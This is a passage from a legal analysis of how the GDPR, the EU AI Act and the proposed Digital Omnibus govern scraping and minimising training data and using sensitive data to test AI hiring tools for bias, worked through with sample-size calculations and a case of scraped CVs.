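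The comparison with a search engine is the weak point, because a search engine directs users to pages that others publish, whereas a developer copies the text and trains on it. The EDPB does not specify how similar the two must be, and it warns that the judgment is not a general exemption. It will also be harder for our company to call sensitive data incidental than it would be for a developer scraping recipes, because anyone who deliberately scrapes CVs can predict that some will mention a disability or a union.

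The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the Board's openness about three limits: controllers may not know what they have collected, developers cannot easily make a model unlearn data, and other authorities and courts share responsibility for some of the legal assessments. These limits also weaken the protection people receive, since a duty to delete sensitive data on discovery is only as effective as the developer's search for that data.

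### Informing the people in the data

Scrapers obtain data indirectly, so Article 14 of the GDPR applies to them. The EDPB does not want commercial developers to rely routinely on the disproportionate-effort exception to the duty to inform people. A developer that invokes it has to weigh, for the dataset as a whole, the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing.

In the EDPB's examples, a developer that scrapes twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers does not have to trace the authors, but one that collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must inform each of them. A corpus of CVs may be very large, like the first dataset, but people write CVs so that strangers can contact them. For recent CVs with working email addresses, the company would find it hard to argue that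 notifying people takes disproportionate effort, and it should send the notices before it removes the addresses.

If the exception applies, the EDPB thinks the public notice that replaces individual ones should explain the legal basis, the categories of data, people's rights and the characteristics of the crawler, and list the sources as fully as possible. A searchable list of web addresses with collection dates is good practice. A developer that re-uses someone else's corpus should also tell people how to contact the original collector.

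### Scraping by universities

Guidelines 03/2026 cover only private entities that scrape external sources for generative AI. A public university that scraped CVs to train an ordinary ranking model would fall outside them, both because it is public and because its model is not generative. The GDPR would still apply in full to the university.

The most important question is whether a university's general research mission justifies mass scraping as a public task. Under the GDPR, the law establishing the task should be clear and its effects foreseeable. A statute providing only that the university "conducts research" is a weak basis for copying the CVs of millions of people who have never heard of the project. Collecting only the data that the research question clearly requires is much easier to defend. The university should ask its data protection officer how the national authority interprets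 the statute.

It is also unclear whether a university could use the reasoning in *GC and Others* for sensitive data it collects by accident. That reasoning depends on what a controller is able to do, so a university's legal form should not matter, but a national research exception under Article 9 would be safer where one exists.

The guidelines are otherwise useful to universities too, because the requirements of data minimisation, accuracy and transparency apply to both public and private controllers. A team that follows the recommended measures will have good evidence of compliance. A university also has a better claim to the exception from notifying each person individually, because Article 14 names scientific research as a typical case for it.

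### The AI Act's rules on data collection

Three provisions of the AI Act concern how developers gather data, but none is a legal basis for doing so. Under Recital 63, the Act should not be read as providing a ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one.

Article 10(2)(b) requires the company to document the origin and original purpose of the data. For the scraped corpus, it would have to record which sites it copied and why those sites held the CVs. A complete record does not make an unlawful collection lawful, and it may even make the problem easier to see, for example if the company notes that people posted their CVs to find work with a single employer.

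Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. Under the template, providers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. The summary overlaps with the GDPR's public notice but cannot replace it, because the summary need not name every source or explain a person's rights. This duty would apply to our company only if its fine-tuning changed the model enough to make the company the provider of a new one.

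Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban depends on what the system does. If the company copied the photographs on CVs to train a model that judges image quality, it would not be building a recognition database, but it would still need a legal basis under the GDPR for every photograph. Having that legal basis would not make a system lawful if the AI Act bans it.

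The Act therefore creates a missing-permission conflict when the company collects data. It requires the data to be representative and well documented but does not itself give the company permission to collect it.

### The Data Omnibus proposals

EU legislators are considering whether to add a permission for AI training to the GDPR. Nothing described here is law yet, and the text has already changed direction twice.

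The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a discussion note from February, describes the two main provisions on AI in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. A new Article 88c would clarify when controllers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, with safeguards including greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would cover sensitive data that remain in AI datasets although the controller did not seek them.

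In April 2026 the Council's presidency, which drafts compromises between the member states, removed Article 88c. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) explains that the article added no legal certainty, because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could use legitimate interest. Several governments also objected to putting a rule for one technology in a law that applies to all technologies, and to singling out one legal basis when controllers are supposed to choose the most suitable. Some feared that an unconditional right to object would be hard to implement in AI systems. Developers could still rely on legitimate interest under the ordinary rules without Article 88c, so Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, was misleading.

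The May draft keeps the exception for residual sensitive data but narrows it. The controller must have tried to avoid such data and must erase any that it finds. If erasure is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for instance because the developer would have to re-engineer the model, the controller must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. The exception would not cover sensitive data that users type into a finished system, or data that the developer needs, such as ethnic origin for a bias test. A developer that scrapes data would be clearly better off than under *GC and Others*, because it would no longer have to show that it resembles a search engine.

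The Council of the EU's May draft also mentioned legitimate interest for AI in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no rule. By September, under the Irish presidency, the idea had returned to the main text. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European teachers' unions (ETUCE), urged governments to reject a leaked draft with a new Article 88bis. On 21 October, the governments adopted a negotiating position that included the article (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

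*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the result. Controllers could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The exception for sensitive data remains, and a separate article deals with pseudonymised data. People would lose the unconditional right to object that the Commission's version would have given them, because under Article 21 they ordinarily have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

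noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, calls the plan a "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), it argues that the article would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, even for people who were never a company's customers and for posts written decades ago. It adds that the safeguards are empty, because Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR apply already. noyb also expects the benefits to go mainly to large American companies that already hold the data.

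The claim that the article makes processing automatically lawful goes too far, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which, as Cornelißen notes, still includes the balancing test. noyb is right, however, that the listed safeguards add little. A more moderate version of its concern is that a court may treat the article as a legislative judgement in favour of AI development when it applies the balancing test. The presidency argued in April that the article's predecessor changed nothing. If the same is true of this article, the legislature has no reason to adopt it, so a court may conclude that it must mean something.

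Supporters want the law to state that developers may rely on legitimate interest. Developers already do, but lawyers have disputed whether they may, and an express rule would reduce the risk of investing in a model that an authority later finds unlawful. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) criticised the Council's earlier drafts for shortening the law and lengthening the recitals, which leaves more to regulators whose strict readings, in Barczentewicz's view, made reform necessary. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, expects the wider package to cut compliance costs and support innovation. These are reasonable arguments for clarity, but Article 88bis would provide only some of it. A company would know that it may invoke legitimate interest, but not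 whether its corpus passes the balancing test.

Accounts of Germany's vote differ. noyb reported that the Council approved the text with German support. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported for the German news site netzpolitik.org that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific and fits APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), in which Austria rejected an earlier compromise. Germany therefore most probably voted no, but its known objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training on personal data. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, names Germany and Ireland as supporters of the technology industry's campaign to weaken data protection. noyb may have been describing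 Germany's general position rather than its vote.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only then. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found in early October that the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely. A company that scrapes CVs today has to pass the existing test and cannot count on Article 88bis to excuse it later. Even if the article passed, it would change little for a public university relying on a public task, because it concerns a legal basis that the university cannot use for its research.

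## How much data to collect: minimisation against representativeness

A team with a legal basis still has to decide how many applications to collect and how much of each to keep. The GDPR appears to set a maximum, because Article 5(1)(c) allows only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The AI Act appears to set a minimum, because Article 10(3) and (4) require data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete. If the minimum exceeded the maximum, no dataset could comply with both laws.

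### Why the two rules do not contradict each other

As Winau argued, what counts as necessary depends on the purpose, so the maximum amount of data the GDPR allows rises with the minimum the AI Act requires. The GDPR also sets its own minimum. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out that the requirement for data to be "adequate" may oblige a controller to process more of it, especially about under-represented groups, because gaps in a dataset can make the results inaccurate or unfair. Training a ranking model only on applicants under forty could therefore breach the GDPR even before Article 10 of the AI Act starts to apply.

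Under the AI Act, representativeness depends more on a dataset's composition than on its size. A thousand applications from many employers may reflect the labour market better than a million from one job board. Completeness depends on the intended purpose, so a dataset can be complete without home addresses if the model doesn't need them. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) observes that the Act sets targets without specifying how to meet them.

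Teams can also minimise data in two ways, which makes it easier to balance minimisation against representativeness. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technical literature, distinguishes horizontal minimisation, which removes whole records, from vertical minimisation, which removes or coarsens information within each record. A team that needs data on more people can collect less about each of them. The university could add two hundred applicants over sixty and drop everyone's photograph, address and exact date of birth.

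Neither law specifies how many older applicants are enough, but statistical methods give a fairly precise number for one common task, testing a finished model for bias.

### How many applicants a bias test needs

Suppose the team wants to know how often its model wrongly rejects qualified applicants in each of two ethnic groups. It expects a rate near 10 per cent and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The standard formula is:

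n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of qualified applicants from each group, p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.05, n is about 139. The group's size hardly affects n, as long as the group is much larger than the sample.

Suppose one group makes up 2 per cent of applicants. A team that collects at random needs about 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 qualified applicants to get 139 from the smaller group. The other 6,811 belong to the larger group, although 139 of them would have been enough. A sample of 6,950 yields 139 from the smaller group only on average, so about half of such samples would fall short. To be 95 per cent sure of reaching 139, the team needs around 8,000 applicants. If it samples the two groups equally, it needs 278 in total.

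| What the team wants to estimate | Qualified applicants, random collection | Qualified applicants, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's rate, to within 5 points | 6,950 | 278 |
| The gap between the two rates, to within 5 points | 7,056 | 554 |
| Each group's rate, to within 2.5 points | 27,700 | 1,108 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of people needed, so the precision the team chooses matters as much as the sampling method. The figures also cover only qualified applicants, so if one applicant in four is qualified, the team has to review four times as many applications.

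Equal sampling reduces the first figure by a factor of 25, but the team can use it only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Random collection requires the same information, because without it the team could not calculate separate rates from its 6,950 applications. A team that tries to minimise data by never recording ethnicity therefore cannot properly test its model, however many applications it collects. Recording ethnicity lets the team collect data from fewer people, but ethnicity is a sensitive attribute, so the team needs a separate permission under Article 9.

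Equal sampling also has drawbacks, because the team has to find 139 members of the smaller group. If it screens people at random, it must ask roughly 6,950 qualified applicants for their ethnicity, even if it keeps only 278 full applications. Recruiting through community organisations would involve fewer people, but those who respond may differ from other members of the group.

An equal sample also misrepresents the applicant population, so the team has to weight its results. If the model wrongly rejects 8 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one, the equal sample gives an average of 14 per cent. Weighted by each group's share of applicants, the true overall rate is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 20, or about 8.2 per cent. This is so close to the larger group's rate that a team that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the smaller group's higher error rate. Because the AI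 Act lets a provider combine datasets, the company could use a proportional sample to measure general performance and an equal one to test for bias.

### Experiments on removing training data

No comparable formula exists for training, because the amount of data needed depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. Researchers have instead removed data and measured the loss of accuracy.

Biega and colleagues did this with recommendation systems, using film ratings from about 2,500 users of the website MovieLens. The systems had all the ratings from 70 per cent of users but only a few from each of the rest. Keeping 15 randomly chosen ratings per person in the second group meant withholding 79 per cent of that group's data. On a rating scale from 0.5 to 5, the typical prediction error then rose from 0.818 to 0.828 for one algorithm and from 0.915 to 0.963 for another. With one rating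 per person, and 99 per cent withheld, the errors were 0.876 and 1.062. These losses are small, partly because the systems could still learn from most users' complete records.

The averages concealed substantial losses for some individuals. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish between preserving average performance and preserving it for every user. A system can discard less data under the second standard. In their results, the largest losses tended to affect users whose predictions had been the most accurate, although they suggest that users whom a system already serves badly lose most. Either way, a stable average is weak evidence that a reduced dataset is adequate for everyone in it.

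Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, removed individual entries from a bank's records of 11,162 customers, so that a model might be trained on one customer's age and another's job. Accuracy dropped by 2 per cent when their best algorithm kept 18.75 per cent of the training data, and by 5 per cent when it kept 6.25 per cent. They then ran the algorithm five times, aiming to remove three quarters of the entries each time. No two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26 per cent.

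This variety matters for the legal test because there may be no single set of "necessary" data. An authority can reasonably ask whether a team could have managed with a much smaller dataset, but it is harder to ask whether each entry was indispensable, since a different selection might have worked equally well.

The algorithms also needed the full dataset to work out what to remove. This kind of minimisation limits what a controller stores and uses later, but it cannot justify having collected everything. It also doesn't reliably protect the people who remain, so a count of records or fields is a poor measure of privacy. Ganesh and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to match original records to the reduced data. In a set of handwritten digits, the risk of a match stayed close to its maximum for most algorithms even after they had removed about four fifths of the data. Removing whole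 records at random did lower the risk, because nobody can find a person who is no longer in the dataset. When the team prioritised removing the most distinctive features, the risk fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

To avoid collecting too much data, a team has to decide when to stop without seeing the rest of the data. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the team collect data in batches, retrain the model after each batch and fit a curve that relates the amount of data to performance. Performance is usually poor at first, then improves steadily and finally levels off. The team stops when the expected gain from further data falls below a threshold.

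In a test on Google reviews of local businesses, this rule, set to one threshold, stopped after collecting 42 per cent of the available ratings. The ideal stopping point, calculated from all the data, was 41 per cent. With a simpler and more common type of curve, the rule overestimated the benefit of further data and did not stop until 61 per cent. The university could apply the same method to batches of applications, but it would have to choose the threshold itself. Shanmugam and colleagues also warn that a controller acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data.

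### Whether more data helps a small group

Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimisation tends to remove people who resemble the majority, because their data are the most redundant, which leaves minorities in the dataset bearing more of the privacy risk. The experiments on films, bank customers and reviews did not compare demographic groups.

Accuracy can suffer too. Data pruning removes less useful training examples, mainly to save computing time. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested several pruning methods on image collections. One method had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred categories, but did very badly on the hardest categories. When it cut the collection to a tenth of its size, it removed some categories entirely.

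Removing examples at random within each category, with larger quotas for the harder ones, worked better. Vysogorets and colleagues explain why with a simplified problem in which one of two equally common categories varies twice as much as the other. The classifier with the lowest average error misclassifies about 4.8 per cent of the easier category and 12.1 per cent of the harder one. If the training data contain twice as many examples of the harder category, both rates become 9.1 per cent, and the average rises only from about 8.5 per cent. The experiments used picture categories rather than demographic groups, but a team that reduces a dataset of job applications should also check the results for each group.

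However, adding data about a group does not always help that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of fine-tuning data fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent. Their four datasets included chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. In the X-rays, the share of older patients made no difference to the model's accuracy on those patients. In the skin images, the model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on pictures from one source if its fine-tuning data contained none from that source.

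Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents the groups before fine-tuning. If it represents them similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other, but if it separates them clearly, each group needs its own examples. A team can measure this separation before deciding whether to collect more data. A group's small share of the earlier training data did not reliably predict whether that group would benefit from more examples. The models had all trained on a mixed sample before the experiment, so the results do not show that a team can leave a group out altogether.

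Under-representation alone therefore does not prove that the university needs more data. Before it collects another thousand applications from people over sixty, it should use a pilot sample to check whether such applications improve the model's results for that age group. If they do not, it can train on fewer. It will still need about 139 qualified applicants over sixty for the bias test, because it cannot otherwise know how well the model works for them.

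### How regulators read "necessary"

Regulators accept very large training datasets, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives the most detailed guidance on how to justify them. According to its *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024), developers must consider in advance which personal data would be useful. They can justify the volume by the need for a representative dataset, by comparing results at different volumes, or by a statistical analysis of the minimum required. The sample-size calculation and the stopping rule are both evidence for such a justification.

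The CNIL also applies data minimisation to the choice of method. If two techniques achieve the same result, developers must prefer the one that uses less personal data, and they must justify any use of deep learning. They should also choose the least intrusive format that serves the purpose, such as an age range instead of a date of birth. As good practice, the CNIL recommends a small pilot study, which may use fictitious or anonymised data.

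Critics could object that this reading makes the principle meaningless, and some of the industry's arguments support that objection. *GDPR & AI*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, cites the CNIL in support of a flexible interpretation. It counts the large volumes of data essential for robust training, high-quality outputs and bias mitigation as "necessary", and treats building a general-purpose model as a sufficient purpose in itself. The think tank CIPL (2025) likewise argues that the models behind generative AI require particularly large and diverse datasets. If the purpose is to build the best possible model, and almost any additional text might improve it slightly, then almost any text counts as necessary.

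The objection is reasonable for one item on the CNIL's list, which lets a developer justify the volume of data by "practices commonly accepted by the scientific community". A field that habitually collects too much could cite its own habit. The other kinds of evidence are more demanding. If a model's accuracy levels off after 40 per cent of the data, its developer will struggle to justify the remaining 60 per cent. A team with a good reason to collect 6,950 applications may still have no reason to keep the photographs.

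The reading is weaker on precision. Shanmugam and colleagues note that British and Norwegian guidance suggests techniques for minimising data but does not define the principle mathematically. Two conscientious teams could therefore choose different error margins and justify collecting very different amounts of data. This is tolerable if they have to explain their margins in advance, because an authority can then compare the explanation with the data they collected.

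### When the purpose is still open

The conflict becomes hard to resolve when nobody can specify what the data must be sufficient for. A tool that ranks job applicants has a known task, a known population and an error that clearly matters. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, so there is no fixed population to represent and no single error rate to estimate. Article 10 of the AI Act does not provide a standard for sufficiency here, because it does not apply to general-purpose models on their own.

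The CNIL accepts a less exact purpose when a developer cannot define every application during training. Under its *AI and GDPR*, the developer may instead describe the type of system and illustrate its main potential functions. *AI system development* (2026) rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too broad. The CNIL expects developers to specify, for example, that they are building a large language model, and to describe the capabilities that are technically feasible. As good practice, they can also list functions they have excluded by design.

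Such a description restricts the types of data more than the quantity. The developer of a model that writes computer code would find it hard to justify collecting family photographs, but "a language model that writes, summarises and translates" could learn something from nearly any text. A stopping rule also does little to limit the quantity, because the developer chooses the performance measure and the kind of model, and both affect how much data seems useful.

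For general-purpose models, minimisation mainly means that the developer leaves out sources and types of data it cannot justify, and filters and cleans the rest. This does restrict developers, but less than the words "limited to what is necessary" suggest. The ordinary test of necessity becomes useful again once someone adapts the model to a particular task. A company that fine-tunes a language model to read CVs knows what the model has to do, so it can measure when more CVs stop improving the result and collect no more.

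The CNIL lets researchers begin with a less detailed objective and add detail as the project advances, because they often cannot define it precisely at the start. Data minimisation still does not let the university collect every attribute that a future provider could need, even though it may not know whether later users of its dataset will study bias by age, disability or region. The university must need the data for a purpose of its own that it can already describe.

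Suppose the university's applications come from Italy and the company wants to sell its tool in Portugal. Article 10(4) will require the company to take account of the Portuguese setting, so it will probably need more data. By then it will have a defined purpose and can collect the missing data on its own legal basis. The university did not have to collect Portuguese applications in advance, but it should record which populations its dataset covers and how precisely someone could use the sample to test a tool on each group.

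## Using sensitive data to test for bias

Testing for bias requires knowing which group each person belongs to. For ethnic origin, religion or disability, that information is special-category data, and this is where the AI Act and the GDPR conflict most sharply. Article 10(2)(f) and (g) of the AI Act require the provider of a high-risk system to look for bias and correct it, but Article 9 of the GDPR bans using the data that would reveal much of it.

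### Why deleting ethnicity does not help

A company could delete every mention of ethnic origin and still build a tool that disadvantages an ethnic minority, because other details can act as proxies for it. Van Bekkum (2025) illustrates this in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* with a fictional case based on a real Dutch audit. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses an AI system to find students who may have registered a false address. The system considers only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Each factor looks neutral but may correlate with ethnicity, and factors that don't reveal ethnicity separately may reveal it in combination. The agency can check for this by trying to predict students' ethnicity from the three factors, but it needs their real ethnicity to know whether the predictions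 are right.

Postcodes, schools and languages could have the same effect in job applications. Official statistics on ethnicity by postcode are a poor substitute for data on the applicants, because they describe the general population. In the real Dutch case, the auditors had no sensitive data and tested for bias against groups that equality law does not protect. Van Bekkum thinks such a test can give a first impression, but an organisation that wants to know about bias against a specific ethnic group still needs data on ethnicity.

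### Traits outside Article 9

The EU's equality directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds: age, disability, sex, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR covers all of these except age and sex. A company can therefore compare its results for men and women, or for applicants under and over sixty, on an ordinary legal basis, without a special exception.

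Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after learning that it was biased against women, according to a 2018 Reuters report that van Bekkum cites. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Article 9 of the GDPR would not have prevented a European employer from testing for the same bias, because gender is not among the special categories of data it protects.

The ban also applies when the company combines age or sex with a trait covered by Article 9 of the GDPR, for instance to compare older women of different ethnic origins. Article 9 also covers trade-union membership and political opinions, which are not among the six grounds in EU non-discrimination law. The company may have to check for bias related to these too, because Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act covers biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights, whether or not they amount to unlawful discrimination.

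### The GDPR's older exceptions

In a 2023 article, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception to allow the use of sensitive data to test for bias. They found one existing exception that sometimes suited the purpose, explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a). But consent is often invalid because the organisation has too much power over the people it asks, as an employer does over job applicants. An organisation can ask volunteers instead, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

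Article 9(2)(g) allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Preventing discrimination is a good candidate, but a controller also needs an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains suitable safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided for the use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI.

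The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) also depends on EU or national law. Some member states have general research laws that can apply even though they don't mention AI, such as section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. If the university is studying whether ranking models disadvantage ethnic minorities, the bias test is itself the research, and a national exception may cover it. The company would find it much harder to use this exception, because checking a product before sale is unlikely to meet the EDPB's six criteria for research. Before the AI Act, the company therefore had little besides consent to rely on.

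### Article 10(5), the first answer

Article 10(5) of the 2024 version of the AI Act supplied the missing law. It allowed providers of high-risk systems to "exceptionally" process special-category data, as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they met six conditions. Recital 70 described this as a matter of substantial public interest, which connected Article 10(5) to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

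Van Bekkum welcomed the attempt to balance data protection against non-discrimination but found the permission too narrow in several ways. For example, only providers could use it. If a Greek company rents a hiring tool to a Dutch employer, the Greek company may test its data but knows little about the Dutch applicants, while the employer, who knows the applicants, had no permission to use their sensitive data for a test.

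Article 10(5) also covered only high-risk systems. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that the dating app Breeze was allowed, and in fact obliged, to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the high-risk list, so the article would not have helped Breeze obtain the data it needed for that adjustment.

The article also covered bias in training, validation and testing datasets. Breeze recommended people whom similar users had liked, so the bias could have come from the algorithm or the mix of users, and correcting a dataset might not have reduced it. The Act did not define "bias", which can mean a calculation error, an unbalanced dataset or a prejudice against a group. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies for procedures to detect bias and proxy discrimination. Van Bekkum feared that smaller providers would not know what to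 look for without such guidance.

These gaps help explain why the European Parliament's researchers still found the law uncertain in February 2025. Article 10(5) applied in addition to the GDPR, so a provider could meet all of its six conditions and still break the GDPR in some other way.

Providers could never rely on Article 10(5), because the AI Omnibus deleted it a few days before it was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

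### The six conditions in Article 4a

Article 4a(1) repeats the old permission for providers of high-risk systems almost word for word. Suppose the company has 7,000 applications and wants to know whether its tool rejects qualified applicants from an ethnic minority more often than other qualified applicants. To use ethnicity data for this test, it must meet every condition in points (a) to (f) and comply with the GDPR.

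Under point (a), the company must show that it cannot detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data, such as invented applications, and anonymised data, which no longer identifies anyone. A substitute that misses the bias does not rule out the use of real data. Van Bekkum adds that a developer usually needs a smaller sample of real data to create representative synthetic data, so it may need the permission even to produce the substitute.

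Point (b) requires technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. The company could store ethnic origin in a separate table, under random codes instead of names, and let the testing software output only error rates for each group. The engineers who choose the model's inputs should not be able to include ethnic origin.

Under point (c), the company must strictly control and document access to the data, and allow it only to authorised people bound by confidentiality obligations. In a small firm, this could mean giving access to two named analysts and logging every query. The sales team and the engineers who build the ranking model would have no access.

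Point (d) is the strictest in practice. Other parties may not receive the sensitive data or access them in any other way. The company may tell a customer that its tool wrongly rejected 20 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of another, provided the figures identify nobody, but it may not send the customer the underlying records. Van Bekkum concludes that providers cannot use the permission to build data-sharing platforms, though they can apparently still receive anonymised data from bodies that collected the data lawfully, such as national statistics offices. The ban has larger consequences for a university that wants to share its dataset.

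Point (e) requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The company therefore has to set a retention period before it starts. If the test finds no bias, the GDPR's storage limitation principle still requires the company to delete the data when it no longer needs them for the test.

Finally, under point (f), the company's records of processing must explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough. The GDPR already requires most controllers to keep these records. The explanation will be more convincing if the company writes it before the test, when it can still choose a less intrusive method.

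Points (b) to (f) largely restate GDPR principles in more detail, as van Bekkum observed about the same conditions in Article 10(5). A company with good data protection practices will already do much of what these points require. The main additions are the absolute wording of point (d) and the duty to justify using sensitive data instead of specific alternatives.

### Deployers and other systems

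Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

Two of van Bekkum's objections are therefore much weaker now. The Dutch employer can now test the Greek company's tool on its own applicants, and Breeze could examine whether its recommendations disadvantage users of a particular ethnic origin. Recital 9 of the AI Omnibus gives the further example of tools that assess eligibility or risk when people apply for public permits or licences. Such a tool, if biased, could exclude certain groups from a public service even though the AI Act does not class it as high-risk.

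Point (d) still makes it hard for the employer and the provider to work together. If the employer finds that the tool wrongly rejects members of a minority, it can report the error rates to the provider, but not the applicants' ethnic origins. The provider then has to look for the cause in its own data, which may not contain the same problem. An employer with few applicants from that minority may also be unable to measure the error rates reliably, and it cannot pool identifiable data with other employers to solve this.

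The employer may look for ethnic bias in its results, but the last sentence of Article 4a(2) specifies that the paragraph does not create a duty to do so. Other laws may still require testing indirectly. For example, equality law required Breeze to prevent discrimination, regardless of the AI Act.

The extension could, oddly, let a customer examine more kinds of bias than the provider of the high-risk system. Article 4a(1), which covers the provider, refers to bias work "in accordance with" Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which concern datasets. Article 4a(2), which covers customers and other providers, does not contain this reference. Van Bekkum concluded from similar wording in Article 10(5) that a provider could not use sensitive data to look for biases in the model itself or in its use in a new setting. If Article 4a(1) is read the same way, only the provider of the high-risk system would face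 this limit.

A less literal reading is more sensible for tests before release. A testing dataset is meant to show how the system behaves, so the company should be able to run the tool on it and compare error rates for each group. Sensitive data from applicants who encounter the tool after release are harder to fit within Article 4a(1), because those data are not part of the datasets used in development.

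### The link to the GDPR and the start date

Recital 9 describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest because they protect people from discrimination and other harm. It also states that Article 4a's limits and safeguards ensure compliance with Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. Article 4a is therefore the EU law that Article 9(2)(g) requires, and a controller that relies on Article 4a should cite both provisions.

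Article 4a already applies, but its exact start date is slightly unclear. Its number places it in Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, so it could have applied from the day it entered into force, 27 July 2026. However, Recital 9 refers to the AI Act's date of application, which another recital gives as 2 August 2026. The difference affects only tests run in that week. A company that used data on ethnicity in the spring of 2026 needs a different exception for that work.

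The legislature deliberately made the permission to use sensitive data available before the duty in Article 10 applies. If the permission had stayed in Article 10, it would have started on 2 December 2027, along with the rules for applicant-ranking systems. Under recital 9, providers should be able to detect and correct bias lawfully while they prepare. The company therefore has about sixteen months to test its tool before anyone can enforce Article 10 against it.

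### Whether Article 6 still applies

A controller that uses special-category data ordinarily needs both an exception under Article 9 and a legal basis under Article 6. Recital 9 calls Article 4a a "legal basis", which could suggest that Article 4a provides both. Recital 63 of the AI Act gives this reading some support, because it allows the Act to provide a ground for processing personal data where the Act does so specifically.

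The stronger argument is that Article 4a does not itself provide a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. It applies "in addition to" the GDPR, and recital 9 links it to Article 9(2)(g) without mentioning Article 6. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* notes that the GDPR requires both a legal basis and an exception, and that all its conditions apply to anyone who relies on the permission in Article 4a. The company should therefore identify a separate basis under Article 6.

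Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation, under Article 6(1)(c), the most plausible basis for providers, because Article 10(2) requires them to examine their data for bias. Article 10 alone would probably fail Wünschelbaum's test for such a basis, but that test is less of an obstacle here because Article 4a(1) specifies the type of data, the purpose and the safeguards. Timing is a bigger problem, because the company has no enforceable duty under Article 10 until December 2027 and so can hardly claim that a legal obligation requires it to test for bias.

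For now, legitimate interest is a safer choice for the company. Van Bekkum cites a 2024 Court of Justice judgment on the Dutch tennis association to support the view that protecting people from discrimination is a legitimate interest. But applicants may object, and if many members of a small group do, the remaining sample may no longer represent that group.

Article 4a(2) creates no duty, so anyone who relies on it will always face the same choice of legal basis. A private employer would normally use legitimate interest. A public employment service could use its public task if national law defines that task clearly enough. Van Bekkum doubts that a private company could rely on a public task, because such a company also pursues its own interests.

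### What "strictly necessary" requires

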